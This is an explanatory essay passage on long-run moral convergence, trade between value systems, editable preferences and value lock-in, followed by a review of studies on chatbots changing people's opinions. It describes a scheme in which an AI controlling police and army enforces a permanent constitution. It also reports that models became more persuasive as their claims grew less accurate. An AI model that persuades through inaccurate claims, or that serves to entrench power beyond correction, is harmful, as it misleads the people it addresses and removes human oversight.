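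MacAskill and Moorhouse think this problem arises whether or not there are independent moral facts. If there are none, they see little reason for people with different starting points to reach the same moral views. If there are, people may converge on the right beliefs, but those beliefs will probably seem strange and demand a lot, so people might accept them without acting on them, or avoid learning them. The argument for this second case is less secure, because it assumes that moral truth is far from what people already want. But people do accept strange discoveries in physics more readily than conclusions that would cost them money.

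Greater wealth could make people more generous even if their values stay the same. Suppose each extra dollar a woman spends on herself benefits her less than the last, while every dollar she gives away seems equally worthwhile to her. Once she spends $100,000 a year on herself, another dollar for herself is worth the same to her as a dollar given away, so she gives away the rest of her income. With an income of $100,000 she gives nothing, and with an income of $1 million she gives away 90 per cent.

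However, some selfish wants may never be satisfied. Someone might want a second galaxy as much as they wanted the first, or want more monuments to themselves than a rival has. Billionaires today also give away little compared with what their wealth could earn. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 per cent of that return, though some may be saving to give later.

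### Trade between people with different values

Two people who disagree about what matters can sometimes both get what they want by trading. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a very good future is this kind of trade among people, some of whom have found the right moral view.

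The hedonists and their rivals could trade too. Suppose they have equal resources and use them separately, so that half of all lives are as pleasant as possible and the other half satisfy as many preferences as possible. By the scores in the table, each group rates the average life at (100 + 5)/2 = 52.5. Both groups would prefer to create lives that score 70 on both measures, if they could. But if the best compromise life scored only 40 on each, they would do better to use their resources separately.

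Trade could also help some of those who cannot speak for themselves. Suppose treating digital minds well would cost their owners 1 unit, and a minority who care about these minds would pay up to 5 units for it. Both sides gain if the minority pays the owners 3. Advanced AI might help find such bargains and enforce the contracts.

Trade works best when people want different things. A group that wants to live in our galaxy can easily make a deal with one that wants to fill distant galaxies with happy beings. Trade is harder between two groups that both want every galaxy, or that agree worship matters most but disagree about which god to worship.

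Bargaining also allows threats. The owners of the digital minds could threaten to torture them unless the minority paid more. Suppose people use 99 per cent of all resources to do good and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 1 = 98. If harm counts a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, and the world is worse than nothing.

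Trade may also fail if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans something that only a minority values. Even so, MacAskill now thinks that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value, up from his earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent.

### Changing wants directly

Everything so far assumes that people already have their own wants when they bargain. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers technologies that would let people choose their wants. Today people can change their wants only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. A digital person's preferences would be stored in code that someone could edit, and neuroscience might eventually allow similar changes to living brains.

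Some people might use this power to make their present views permanent. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt, and a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might feel pressure to lock in whatever opinions their neighbours considered decent. Parents and companies could also choose the values of the children or digital minds they created.

Other people's values might keep changing. Some writers on AI worry about a loop in which machines give people whatever they want while also helping to change what they want. Each change might seem reasonable to the people making it, but if every generation accepts any change that keeps 90 per cent of its values, as little as 12 per cent of the original values may be left after twenty generations. Critics reply that a very capable AI that shared our values would foresee this and prevent it. Perhaps it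 would, but it would then have to put an earlier generation's wishes ahead of those of the people it was serving.

### Lock-in

Under lock-in, one set of values becomes very hard to change. MacAskill borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider values locked in once powerful people and machines hold only a few of the values they might have held and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The government and its laws can still change under this definition.

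MacAskill answers the common objection that nothing lasts by arguing that technology may remove the reasons every empire and creed so far has changed or fallen. Past rulers died and could not fully control what their successors wanted, and new inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. Digital minds need not die, and rulers could design obedient successors. Invention would slow down if there were little left to discover. One country might also become so powerful that it had no rivals, or every country might become too hard to conquer.

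He describes how a dominant government could make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give the AI control of the police and army. Copies stored in different places would protect the AI from destruction. As the working versions learned and changed, an original copy would check that they still had the same goal.

A government could start with much less control than this. If it can hold power for ten years, it may use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. If it has a 20 per cent chance of losing power in the first period, and the risk halves in each later one, it has about a 65 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, it would have only an 11 per cent chance of surviving ten periods.

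The plan depends on technology that doesn't yet exist, above all AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers gave them. MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter, because powerful people have often tried to keep their power and suppress rival beliefs.

Lock-in would stop value drift, but it could also stop moral progress. Part of the change in attitudes that surveys record comes from younger people replacing older ones. This source of change would end if older people never died, or if they decided what values younger people would hold. Some forms of lock-in, such as a permanent ban on torture, might still be worth having.

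### What AI systems already do to opinions

Chatbots may already influence what people think, and many chatbots have similar values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the value profiles of language models with those of people. The models clustered at the edge of the human range, and more tightly than any human population, though smaller open-source models varied more. Using language models may also make people's writing less opinionated. In an experiment for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side on the question.

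A feedback loop could reduce variety further, because models learn from users who have learned from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, worked out when such a loop reinforces itself. In their model, one AI learns the opinions of N − 1 users and reports back a combined view, which the users treat as independent evidence. If the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of b, old opinions gain weight on every round trip when

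(N − 1) × a × b > 1

With 100 users and weights of 0.2, each round trip multiplies the weight of old opinions by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Old opinions soon outweigh what the users observe for themselves, and everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. With weights of 0.05, the multiplier is 0.25 and the group finds the truth. The proof shows that the answer will be wrong in the first case, but not how wrong. It also concerns a question of fact, so it doesn't directly show that people would come to share final values.

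Qiu and colleagues then analysed 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, after controlling for differences between individuals, the estimated effect was still negative but could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence. The variety of messages may also have changed because people used ChatGPT for different things, even if their views stayed the same.

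Experiments give clearer evidence that chatbots can change opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, in conversations covering 707 political issues. Conversations in which the model argued for one side lasted about nine minutes, and the most advanced models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A follow-up on one model found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

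Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. This suggests that much of the effect came from changing people's factual beliefs rather than their final values. But what people learned was not always true, because the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

People may also act differently without changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that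 produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, so the models seem to have got them to act on views they already held. The researchers paid people to take part, and signing a petition takes very little effort.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate acts such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Views on how much to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently.

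The sample is small. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way on a second try even if nobody argues. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out, and the control group's average rating barely changed. But that average combined high and low ratings, which could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Even if the chatbot did change people's ratings, someone who became more forgiving of the manager may care about fairness as much as before and have just thought of an excuse for her.

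None of these experiments shows that a chatbot changed anyone's final values. A better test would correct any false claims afterwards. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to oppose a new airport by exaggerating the noise. If he drops his opposition when he learns the true figures, the chatbot changed only his beliefs. If he accepts the figures and still opposes the airport, he may have come to care more about quiet, or he may just dislike changing his mind. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether, a year later, he would also pay more to live on a quiet street.
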